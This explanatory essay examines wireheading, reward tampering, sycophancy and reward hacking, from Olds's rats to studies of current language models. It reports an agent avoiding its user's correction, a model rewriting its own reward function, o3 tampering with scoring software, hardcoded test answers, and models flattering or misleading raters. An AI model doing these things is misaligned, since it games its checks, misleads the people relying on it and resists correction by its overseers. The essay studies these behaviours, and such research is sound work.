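Wireheading gets its name from wires in the brain. In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds was studying a region of the rat brain thought to control sleep when one of his electrodes missed its target. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) describes how the rat kept going back to the place where it had last received a small shock. Olds later starved the rat for a day and put food at the ends of both arms of a T-shaped platform. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm. It learned to go there and stop, and it never went on to the food.

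Olds and Peter Milner published the first full experiment in 1954. Rats could press a lever to send a current into their own brains. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that each three-hour session with the current on was followed by 30 minutes with it off, and that the experimenters counted the 30-second intervals in which a rat pressed at least once. The experiment used 15 rats, according to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. The four with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, responded in 75–92% of the intervals with the current on and 6–21% with it off. A rat with its electrode in the corpus callosum responded in 6% with the current on and 3% with it off.

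Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, put a pedal at the end of a maze to test whether rats wanted the current or pressed out of some compulsion that came from being in a small box. On the first day, the rats' first run, before they had received any current, took over 100 seconds. On the following days, the first run took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds. Other rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and put up with more pain to reach the current than hungry rats did to reach food. One rat stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. The effect depended on where the electrode was, though, and rats with electrodes further forward slowed down a lot when they had the pedal all day.

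These rats may have been seeking something other than pleasure. *Seeking motivation and reward* notes that researchers first assumed the current felt good, and later observed that it also makes animals sniff, explore and work harder for other rewards. The rats also began to seek the current only after receiving it, not by working out how their brains learn.

### Agents that want reward by definition

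Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), considered much more capable agents, modelled on AIXI, and gave them a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its inputs with any others. An agent that wants the highest possible reward input will use the box, because it can then choose that input at every step. After that, only damage to its code can reduce its reward. Ring and Orseau found that, under reasonable conditions, it therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

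"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compared a reward-seeking agent with agents that seek a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge, when each could rewrite its own inputs. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as intended, because an agent can't learn anything about the world from inputs it has written itself.

Bill Hibbard replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent can evaluate the world as its model represents it, rather than its inputs. The tomato robot would then want wet soil, and it would know that putting the sensor in a cup leaves the soil dry. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that agents with bad models have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

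Everitt and colleagues make a similar proposal for agents that could change their own reward function. Their example is a small grid in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

$$R_t=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the area})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the area}).$$

The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts with the wrong values, −1 for diamonds and 1 for rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the values to 1 and −1. The agent can also switch either value itself by standing on a particular square.

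Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks. An agent that wants as much reward as possible sets both values to 1 and collects everything, for a reward of 3 per step. Everitt and colleagues' alternative is an agent that evaluates future situations by the reward function it has now. In symbols, when it plans at time $k$ it maximises

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\theta_k)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\theta_t),$$

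where $S_t$ is the situation at time $t$. This agent gains nothing by making rocks and diamonds both count as 1 later, because it will still evaluate the result by today's values.

One version of this agent takes into account that a new reward function would change what it does later, so it avoids the user, keeps the wrong values and collects the two rocks. The other version plans as though it will always act on its present function, so it has no reason to seek or avoid correction. It lets the user correct the values and then collects the diamond. Neither version is safe under all conditions. For example, if other people can see an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

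These results are about agents defined to maximise reward or some variant of it. They show what such an agent would have reason to do, but not whether training produces one.

### An agent that is unsure what its reward measures

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, try to get closer to that question with an agent that has to learn what its goal is. Applied to the tomato robot, their argument goes roughly as follows:

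1. The robot considers different hypotheses about what its reward depends on.
2. Its experience fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the soil and the hypothesis that it depends on the sensor's reading.
3. It isn't almost certain from the start that the soil is what matters.
4. It will run an experiment to find out if the expected benefit is greater than the cost.
5. It is able to intervene, and people can't reliably stop it.
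6. So it will eventually intervene in its own reward.

The fourth premise is stronger than it may look. Suppose watering earns the robot 0.6 per step, it has 1,000 steps left, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that only the reading matters. It can test this by putting the sensor in a cup of water for one step. If only the reading matters, it will earn 1 on this step and every later one, 400 more in total than watering would earn. If the soil matters, it earns nothing on this step and loses 0.6. The expected gain is $0.1\times400=40$ and the expected loss is $0.9\times0.6=0.54$. If the robot cared only about the next step, the expected gain would be just 0.04, less than the expected loss, so it would leave the sensor alone. Cohen and colleagues discuss making agents short-sighted in this way, known as myopia, as one remedy.

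The second premise is true as long as nobody has interfered with the sensor, and the fifth depends on how capable the robot is. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* compares stopping an advanced agent to beating the program AlphaGo at Go, but a robot with a cup of water may not need to outwit anyone.

The first premise is the most doubtful for trained policies. The robot in this argument is unsure what its goal is, infers one from its rewards, and then pursues it. The CoinRun agent doesn't seem to have done this. It ran right, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it had hypotheses about where its points came from. If a policy already wants healthy tomatoes and discovers that its reward depends on a sensor, it learns something about its training but doesn't gain a new goal.

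The robot could be trying to find out either what produces reward or what the gardener meant to reward. Putting the sensor in the cup answers the first question by showing that only the reading matters. It doesn't help with the second, because a reward that the robot faked isn't evidence of what the gardener wants. Cohen and colleagues are right that no observation could refute the hypothesis that people wanted the reward itself to be sent. But no observation could refute the rival hypothesis either, so the robot's conclusion depends on its starting assumptions. Even a little knowledge of gardeners should lead it to think they are much more likely to want tomatoes.

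Everitt and colleagues describe an agent of this second kind, which treats its rewards and instructions as evidence of what the user wants. It has no reason to fake evidence, and it ignores sources it doesn't trust. But it never directly observes what the user wants, so it can't learn from experience how the evidence relates to it. The designer has to specify that relationship, and if the designer gets it wrong, the agent may ignore a genuine correction.

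### A planner whose desires follow its rewards

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes how a system could plan, learn from reward and still not want reward. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he imagines an agent that makes plans to satisfy its desires, and a demon that edits those desires. Whenever the agent gets more or less reward than its desires predicted, the demon makes whatever the agent was thinking about more or less desirable. The demon stands for a learning algorithm and understands nothing about the world. Together they form a system that learns to get reward, but the agent by itself just wants the things the demon has made desirable.

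A reward-trained agent could come to want reward itself. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, a desire for reward and nothing else. Which drive develops, if either does, depends partly on the order in which the agent learns things.

Suppose that harvesting ripe tomatoes earns our robot a reward of 10. Let $V_h$ be how much it wants the harvest and $V_s$ how much it wants the signal. The demon adjusts these in response to the error

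$$\delta=r-(V_h+V_s).$$

If the robot learns about harvests first, $V_h$ rises to 10 and the error falls to 0. When the robot later learns that a signal accompanies every harvest, there is no error left to correct, so $V_s$ stays at 0. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". We learn as children that we like sweets, so learning as adults that certain brain signals accompany them doesn't make us want the signals.

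If the robot knows about both from the start and the demon divides the credit equally, $V_h$ and $V_s$ both end up at 5, which gives the robot a weak wireheading drive. It can foresee that with the sensor in a cup it would get the signal without any tomatoes, but it values that at 5 and a real harvest at 10, so it still prefers to harvest.

Now suppose it tries the cup once, perhaps by accident. It expected 5 and gets 10, so the demon makes the signal more desirable. If the robot goes on to experience both real harvests and faked signals, its desires can match its rewards in every case only if

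$$V_h+V_s=10\quad\text{and}\quad V_s=10,$$

which means that $V_h=0$. The robot now wants only the signal. It has become like Olds's rats, which also began to seek the current after they had received it.

A planner that foresees this has a reason to avoid the cup, like Turner's agent that stays away from the blueberry. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives the example of never trying cigarettes for fear of becoming addicted. An agent that protects its desires will protect bad ones too, like the agent that avoided the user so it could keep collecting rocks. Not every agent will protect its desires, though. People often welcome changes in what they want and think of them as growing wiser.

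Byrnes's essay treats this as one side of a broader problem, to which it offers no general solution. If training fits desires to reward too closely, the agent comes to want whatever the reward function wrongly rewards, including the signal itself. Developers could stop updating its desires, but then the fit may be too loose. If our robot has learned to want red tomatoes and the gardener plants a yellow variety, the robot will leave the yellow ones on the vine. What an agent wants when its desires stop changing can also depend on accidents of what it learned first. And a desire for something vague, like human flourishing, may lead to strange choices in situations nobody considered when the agent acquired it.

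Byrnes's agent is also quite different from today's language models. Its designers built it to plan using separate, learned desires, and it learns continuously. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning starts, so "finders keepers" protects them less than it protects a robot that learns about harvests before it learns about reward.

### Pleasure and the things that please us

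Philosophers have long debated a similar question about people. According to psychological hedonism, we want only pleasure for its own sake, and want food, friends and success as ways of getting it. In the classic reply, Joseph Butler's *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) argued that we enjoy things because we already want them. If a hungry person didn't want food, getting food would be no more satisfying than getting a stone. Butler concluded that we must have desires for things other than pleasure.

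This reply isn't conclusive, because we can enjoy an unexpected smell without having wanted it, and a desire that comes before a pleasure could still be a desire for an earlier pleasure of the same kind. But Butler was right that finding something pleasant is different from wanting it as a means to pleasure.

Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, explains desire in terms of pleasure and rejects the idea that pleasure depends on desire. When you imagine eating a tomato, your brain responds with some degree of pleasure, which becomes part of how you represent the meal. To want the tomato is to represent eating it as pleasant in this way. Carruthers thinks pleasure represents how good a thing is for a creature's survival and reproduction, although the creature doesn't experience it in those terms. His account doesn't imply the hedonist view that pleasure is what you want, because you want the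 meal and the pleasure is how your mind represents its value.

If Carruthers is right, a wire that produces pleasure makes a worthless activity seem valuable, so a rat pressing the pedal is under something like an illusion. But this description may not fit the rats if the current makes them want without enjoying. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* describes Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge's theory, which distinguishes wanting from enjoying. On this theory, drugs make the brain more sensitive to drug cues, so addicts are strongly drawn to the drug whether or not it gives them pleasure.

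In both people and machines, a signal that helps to form a desire need not be what the desire is for. The comparison is weaker on timing, since on Carruthers's account pleasure affects a choice while we are making it, whereas the reward in most training only changes the policy afterwards. In Byrnes's planner, the closest thing to anticipated pleasure is the value it assigns to an imagined plan, and reward corrects that value. Byrnes also warns that human feelings of pleasure have a complicated relationship to the brain's actual reward signal. So even if hedonism were true of people, it wouldn't follow that trained systems want reward.

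### What tampering is evidence of

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), which Turner cites, Denison and colleagues describe a model that was rewarded first for flattery and later for altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The model then altered its own reward function in roughly 1 trial in 4,000. Training it to stop the earlier kinds of gaming made this tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it. So tampering can emerge without direct training, although it was very rare in this model, which is now old.

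We can't tell from those few cases what the model wanted, because tampering can serve many aims. Everitt and colleagues' rock collector avoids the user because it wants rocks, and this interferes with the process that sets its reward. Ring and Orseau's agent does want reward, but once it is in the delusion box, it behaves just like an agent that wants to survive.

Where a system intervenes can narrow down what it wants. If our robot wants the sensor to read "wet", it has a reason to use the cup but not to rewrite the program. If it wants a high reward number, either method works, and it should choose whichever is easier or safer. If it only wants healthy tomatoes, it should normally do neither, though it might fake a reading to stop the gardener from replacing it with a worse robot.

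To rule out that last motive, the gardener could convince the robot that its rewards no longer affect whether it stays in the greenhouse. If it then takes the sensor out of the cup and goes back to watering, it probably wanted to stay. If it leaves the sensor in the cup, it may want the reading or the reward. The gardener could help to tell these apart by rewriting the program so that wet readings earn nothing. A robot that wants the reward should take the sensor out if it notices the change. One that wants the reading should leave it in, but so would a robot that keeps it there out of habit.

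## Helpfulness or rater approval in feedback training

An assistant trained on people's ratings can earn reward without helping, because a reply that only sounds helpful may score as well as one that helps. The best-studied result is sycophancy, in which the assistant agrees with users or flatters them when they need to hear something else. Sycophancy doesn't establish that an assistant wants approval, because a habit or a mistaken belief could produce the same replies.

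### How raters' mistakes become rewards

A reward model's scores reflect how often raters choose one reply over another. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering reply to a more accurate one. The usual formula then fits best if the flattering reply scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Training can turn this small difference into a large one. With the standard penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by

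$$e^{\Delta r/\beta}=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58. A model that at first flattered in 10% of such cases would end up flattering in about 86% of them, although 40% of raters preferred accuracy.

Careless ratings do less damage than shared biases. If raters click at random a tenth of the time, the gap between scores shrinks, but the better reply still scores higher. A mistake that most raters make gives the worse reply the higher score, and collecting more ratings from similar people won't fix it.

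Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a shared bias of this kind in ratings Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, then used those features to predict which reply the rater chose. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%.

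They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which analysed three sets of ratings. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to the website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset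 designed to capture diverse values, disfavoured it by 2.3.

If raters often reward appropriate agreement, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general. Language models used as raters can add their own biases. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude for a grading guide on supportiveness, the guide rewarded validating users' views and penalised challenging them. They picked 20 such values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and trained a small Llama model with guides for them. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests when the guides emphasised these values, compared with 36.9% when they emphasised the opposite.

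### More convincing but no more correct

We have to measure correctness and approval separately to find out whether training on feedback improves replies or only makes them more appealing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) for a model that answered questions about long passages and another that wrote programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program.

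Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more correct. The evaluators were also fooled more often, approving 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. This figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with a more general reward model, and for wrong programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. When the researchers instead rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

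This doesn't show that the models wanted to fool anyone. The programming model's reward came from the two simplest tests for each problem, which the researchers used in place of a hurried human check, so no person judged its programs during training. It learned to write tangled programs that passed simple tests, and these also got past the students, who mostly relied on simple tests of their own. A desire for proxy features, or just a habit of producing them, explains this at least as well as a desire for the students' approval.

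The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed the same gap in ChatGPT, a commercial product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that a new reward for thumbs-up clicks, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

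Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The small group of users who tried it liked it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and relied on the users' judgement. It completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later. In a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

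### When a higher score means less help

An imperfect score can be a good guide at first but become a bad one as training continues. This is called over-optimization, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of how it happens.

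They represent a policy $\pi$ by a list of numbers, $\eta^\pi(s,a)$, that record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less. Its expected total reward is then

$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces. Training moves the policy through this shape in roughly the direction that raises the score fastest. If the score and the true goal are similar enough, training at first improves performance on both. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can only move along it. The direction along the face that raises the score may lead away from the true goal.

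In a simplified, invented example, a reply has room for 12 sentences, each of which either checks the user's work or reassures the user. A checking sentence adds 2 to help and 1 to the score, while a reassuring sentence adds 1 to help and 2 to the score. Starting from empty replies, the fastest way to raise the score is to add two reassuring sentences for every checking one. The reply is full at 4 checking sentences and 8 reassuring ones, with a help value of 16 and a score of 20. After that, the score can rise only if reassuring sentences replace checking ones. With 12 reassuring sentences, the score reaches 24 but help falls to 12.

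In experiments with small artificial environments, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They also devised a rule for when to stop training, based on a limit on how far the score could differ from the true goal. The rule prevented every such fall, but it is conservative, and using it lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment. They report that Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in language models, and that the fall was gentler when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

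A policy that wanted nothing would show the same pattern, so over-optimization is evidence about the score and the training process but doesn't by itself show what, if anything, a policy wants.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with a simulated user who pushed for a particular answer over five messages. In 390 scenarios about sycophancy, failure rates ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The most common failure was to abandon a well-supported position when the user insisted without offering new evidence. Of the failures that the automated judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

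Newer models aren't reliably less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a sycophancy score of 1.43 on a scale from 1 to 5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview a score of 1.42. But sycophancy isn't inevitable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with single messages and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user before the message made every model more sycophantic, by 7 points on average.

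### What the theories say this assistant wants

Suppose developers trained an assistant in the standard way. Raters compared replies before anyone had tried the advice in them, a reward model learned from the raters' choices, and the reward model then scored the assistant's replies during training. The assistant's weights are now fixed. The theories of content differ on what the assistant wants, if it wants anything.

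| Theory | Help | Features raters like | Approval | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward theory | Doubtful, even with the reward model included | Only with the reward model included | Perhaps, with the reward model included | No |
| Function-based theory | No | Yes | Not actual approval | At most one content among several |
| Behavioural criterion | If it would help at the cost of approval | If it would seek them when they neither help nor please | If it would adapt to each rater's taste | If it would follow the score against the rater's opinion |
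| Representational criterion | If predicted help guides its choice | If these features guide its choice | If the rater's predicted opinion guides its choice | If the predicted score guides its choice |

On the reward theory, the assistant by itself wants none of these things, because its representations never drove its learning. If we count the reward model as part of the system, the system most likely wants the features, since the reward model plausibly represents them and bases its scores on them. The combined system wants approval only if the reward model also represents what a rater would think. It wants to be helpful only if the reward model distinguishes helping from sounding helpful, and the ratings never required that distinction. Nothing in the system has to represent the reward, which is just the reward model's output.

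On a function-based theory, the assistant can want only what helps explain why training reinforced its replies. Any help the replies gave came too late to explain this, so help isn't what the assistant wants. The features of the replies do explain it, and they include sound advice wherever raters could recognise it. Raters' actual approval of the replies doesn't, because no rater had to read the replies that the reward model scored, although earlier raters' approval explains why the model scores replies as it does. Reward is only part of the explanation, so it is at most one of several things the assistant wants.

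The behavioural criterion identifies what the assistant wants by what it would do in cases where the candidates call for different behaviour. If it would give an unwelcome correction because the user needs it, it wants to help. If it would find ways to include compliments that it knows will neither help nor please anyone, it wants the compliments themselves. If it would be blunt with raters who like bluntness and warm with those who like warmth, regardless of which helps more, it wants approval. If it would write replies that raters hate after a software fault reversed the scores, it wants reward.

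On the representational criterion, what the assistant wants depends on which prediction it uses to choose its reply. If it compares drafts by how well their advice would work, it wants to help. If it compares them by tone and layout, it wants those features. If it compares them by the rater's predicted opinion, it wants approval, and if it compares them by the predicted score, it wants reward. It may have all of these predictions but use only one.

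Researchers have begun to look for such differences inside models. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted Google's open model Gemma-2 to agree with users out of warmth, to gain approval or to avoid conflict. A classifier given only the replies was right 57.8% of the time, while probes of the model's internal activity separated the three perfectly. But the probes may have been detecting the instructions rather than a motive. They were still 96.7% accurate when situations replaced the instructions, but they may then have been detecting the kind of situation. Adding the activity pattern for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced most of the behaviour. Removing the patterns that distinguished the three changed little, so the model didn't need them to be sycophantic.

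The behaviours that people call sycophancy may also not share a single motive. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats praise and agreement with false claims as separate behaviours, and reports that researchers can strengthen or weaken each separately.

### Habit, belief or a wish to please

Suppose an assistant compliments everyone who shows it a business plan. It may do so out of habit, because it believes compliments help people, or because it wants to please its rater. We could distinguish these explanations by observing the assistant in two cases. In the first, it knows that the rater finds compliments irritating but that users do better work after receiving them. In the second, it knows that the rater loves compliments but that they lead users to stick with bad plans.

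| Why it gives compliments | Rater dislikes them, but they help | Rater likes them, but they do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Continues | Continues |
| Belief that they help | Continues | Stops |
| Wish to please the rater | Stops | Continues |

Telling the assistant only that the rater dislikes compliments isn't enough to distinguish wanting to help from wanting approval, because an assistant that wants to help might also stop giving compliments if it trusts the rater's judgment. We also need to distinguish the rater from the user, since they may be different people with different tastes, and an assistant might want to please only one of them.

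Some models behave as if they want to please the user. The models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those who seemed open to it. But a model that doesn't want anyone's approval could also have learned this pattern from human writing, in which people often give in to someone stubborn.

Pulipaka and colleagues also instructed the models to prioritise accuracy, which cut GPT-6-Astra's failure rate from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. This rules out a habit that operates regardless of context, though the models could still have a habit that instructions can switch off. An assistant that wants to please might take the instruction as a sign of what its developers like, while one that wants to help might take it as a sign of what users need. The models also became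 colder. In scenarios testing whether they responded properly to users' feelings, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Only correcting a false belief that agreement helps would have given the models no reason to stop acknowledging people's feelings, so the instruction may have changed their general style instead.

Another explanation for agreement, though not for praise, is that the model comes to think the user is right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took questions that four recent models could answer correctly and added a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models often adopted the wrong answer when the claim came from the user, but far more often when it came from a seemingly credible source. When the user and such a source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the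 source's.

The researchers also asked each model the same questions under two conditions, telling it in one that the user would see its answer and in the other that only a private grader would. In both, they told it that its score depended only on accuracy. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way, whereas a model that agreed just to please the user should have given the right answer in private. This is good evidence that a wish for the user's approval is not the main explanation, at least for factual questions, though the models followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

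The same tendency to defer can also be useful. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a challenge with no new information can lead a model to correct itself if the model has room to reason before answering. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but also followed credible sources less often (27% against 98%). When they removed from open models a small set of weights that supported sycophancy, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

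If ratings had taught assistants to want approval, one might expect sycophancy to appear mainly after training on ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, because earlier training on example answers had already brought the models to at least 92% of their final level. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This weakens the usual view that sycophancy comes from training on ratings, but the example answers may themselves have come from assistants trained that way, and a model could also learn to want approval by imitating people who want it.

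*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) contrasts human sycophancy, which is deliberate and aimed at a goal, with AI sycophancy, which results from a system's design, data and training objectives. But a behaviour that results from training can still be aimed at a goal. The private-grader test is more informative than the behaviour's origin, but it covers only questions with correct answers. A model may praise a bad poem without changing its view of any fact. Researchers could test whether it wants approval by showing it the same poem several times, each time with a different rater who dislikes compliments purely as a matter of taste, and checking whether the praise disappears.

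## What reward hacking shows: a wrong goal, a wrong belief or no goal

A system scored by a program can also earn reward without doing what its developers wanted. A well-known example is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

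This is reward hacking, which means getting high reward through behaviour the designers did not intend, whatever the agent's motive. OpenAI wrote that the agent put acquiring reward signals above other measures of success, but an agent that had only learned to steer in a circle in that lagoon would have behaved the same way.

### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), define the conditions for hacking without mentioning the agent's mind at all. Let $R$ be what the designers care about, $\tilde R$ the reward they use in training, and $J$ the expected total of either under a given policy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

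$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi)<J_{\tilde R}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi)>J_R(\pi').$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the reward but makes things worse.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If only the attic earns reward, the pair of reward functions is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. If the attic and the bedroom both earn reward, no choice of rooms makes the pair hackable. But the pair becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic with a probability of 60%, and otherwise nothing, earns an expected reward of 0.6, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing, although the owner would prefer the clean kitchen. The researchers prove that if every randomised policy is available, two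 reward functions are always hackable unless they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant.

So almost any imperfect reward can be hacked in principle. Whether training finds the hack and what a system wants when it uses one are separate questions.

### Hacking and seeking

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, or choosing actions by reasoning about what will earn reward. A model can do either without the other:

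- **Hacking without seeking.** The boat-racing agent got high reward in an unintended way, but it had no concept of a reward model.
- **Seeking without hacking.** A model sees that it could hardcode the answers to some unit tests, but decides not to because a grader would probably notice.
- **Both.** The model concludes that hardcoding would score higher, and does it.
- **Neither.** A model solves a coding task as intended and never thinks about what would score well.

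Meinke argues that current models are fairly consistently reward-seeking. In Meinke's view, such models behave well under competent oversight but will misbehave when they expect graders to be absent, hackable or imperfect. Meinke sometimes prefers the terms "score-seeking" or "grader-sycophancy", because a model may be trying to please an imagined overseer rather than thinking specifically about training reward.

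### Three explanations of one program

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that gives the day of the week for any date, and supplies five tests. The model writes a function that looks up those five dates in a list of expected answers. It passes every test and is useless for other dates. There are at least three explanations:

- **A wrong goal.** The model wants the tests to pass, or wants the score that passing brings, and knows that the user wants something else.
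- **A wrong belief.** The model wants to do what the user asked, and believes that the user asked only for code that passes the tests.
- **A habit.** Training rewarded code like this when problems were hard and tests were visible. The model now writes such code in similar situations, with no goal in view.

These explanations lead to different predictions about what the model will do if we change the situation.

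| Change | Wrong goal | Wrong belief | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user explains that the function must work for any date | Keeps the list, unless it expects someone to check other dates | Writes a general function or admits that it can't | Keeps the list, unless the new wording triggers a different habit |
| The user removes the tests | Writes what it thinks will score well, or loses interest if it only wanted those tests to pass | Writes a general function | Writes ordinary code, or invents a few dates and lists them |
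| A new shortcut appears, such as a results file the model can edit | Takes it if it is easier or safer | Takes it only if it thinks the user would accept that | Misses it, unless it resembles shortcuts that earned reward |
| Someone asks whether the user wanted this | Knows that the user didn't, but may hide it | Says yes and describes the list openly | Gives an answer unconnected with why it wrote the list |

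The wrong goal could be to pass the five tests or to get a high score. If the user says that the five tests no longer count and that a hidden set will determine the score, a model that wants to pass the five tests keeps its list of hard-coded answers. A model that wants a high score writes a general function, and so does a model that wants to help.

Continuing to cheat after a clear explanation is strong evidence against a misunderstanding, while stopping is only weak evidence for one. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely. After the user explains what the function is for, the chance that the model drops its list is 90% if it had a wrong belief, 40% if it has a wrong goal (it may expect a stricter check) and 30% if it has a habit. With these invented numbers, the probability of a wrong belief rises from 33% to 56% if the model drops the list, and falls to 7% if the model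 keeps it.

All of this assumes that the model understands and believes plain statements. Without some such assumption, any of the explanations could fit any behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies.

### Models that know what the user wants

METR, which independently tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 often cheated on programming tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and tampered with the software's timing. METR detected hacking in about 30% of o3's attempts at one set of research tasks but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. This may be partly because models could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

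When METR asked o3 after a hack whether its behaviour fitted the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten, so it is hard to argue that o3 had misunderstood the request. But it may not have had those intentions in mind while it was working, just as someone who drives to their old house out of habit can tell you, when asked, that they meant to go to the new one.

A better test is to say in advance that hacking isn't allowed. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's own tests, includes results for coding problems with no honest solution. *Reward Hacking* gives these rates for two Claude models, along with rates for impossible tasks in which the models operated a computer through its screen:

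| Task and model | No warning | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Computer use, Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

A misunderstanding about what is allowed might explain the hacks that the warning prevented, but it can't easily explain the ones that remained. The warning's effect on Mythos Preview is also evidence against the explanation that the model hacks out of habit, regardless of instructions. A model with a wrong goal might also hack less after the warning if it took the warning as a sign that someone would check.

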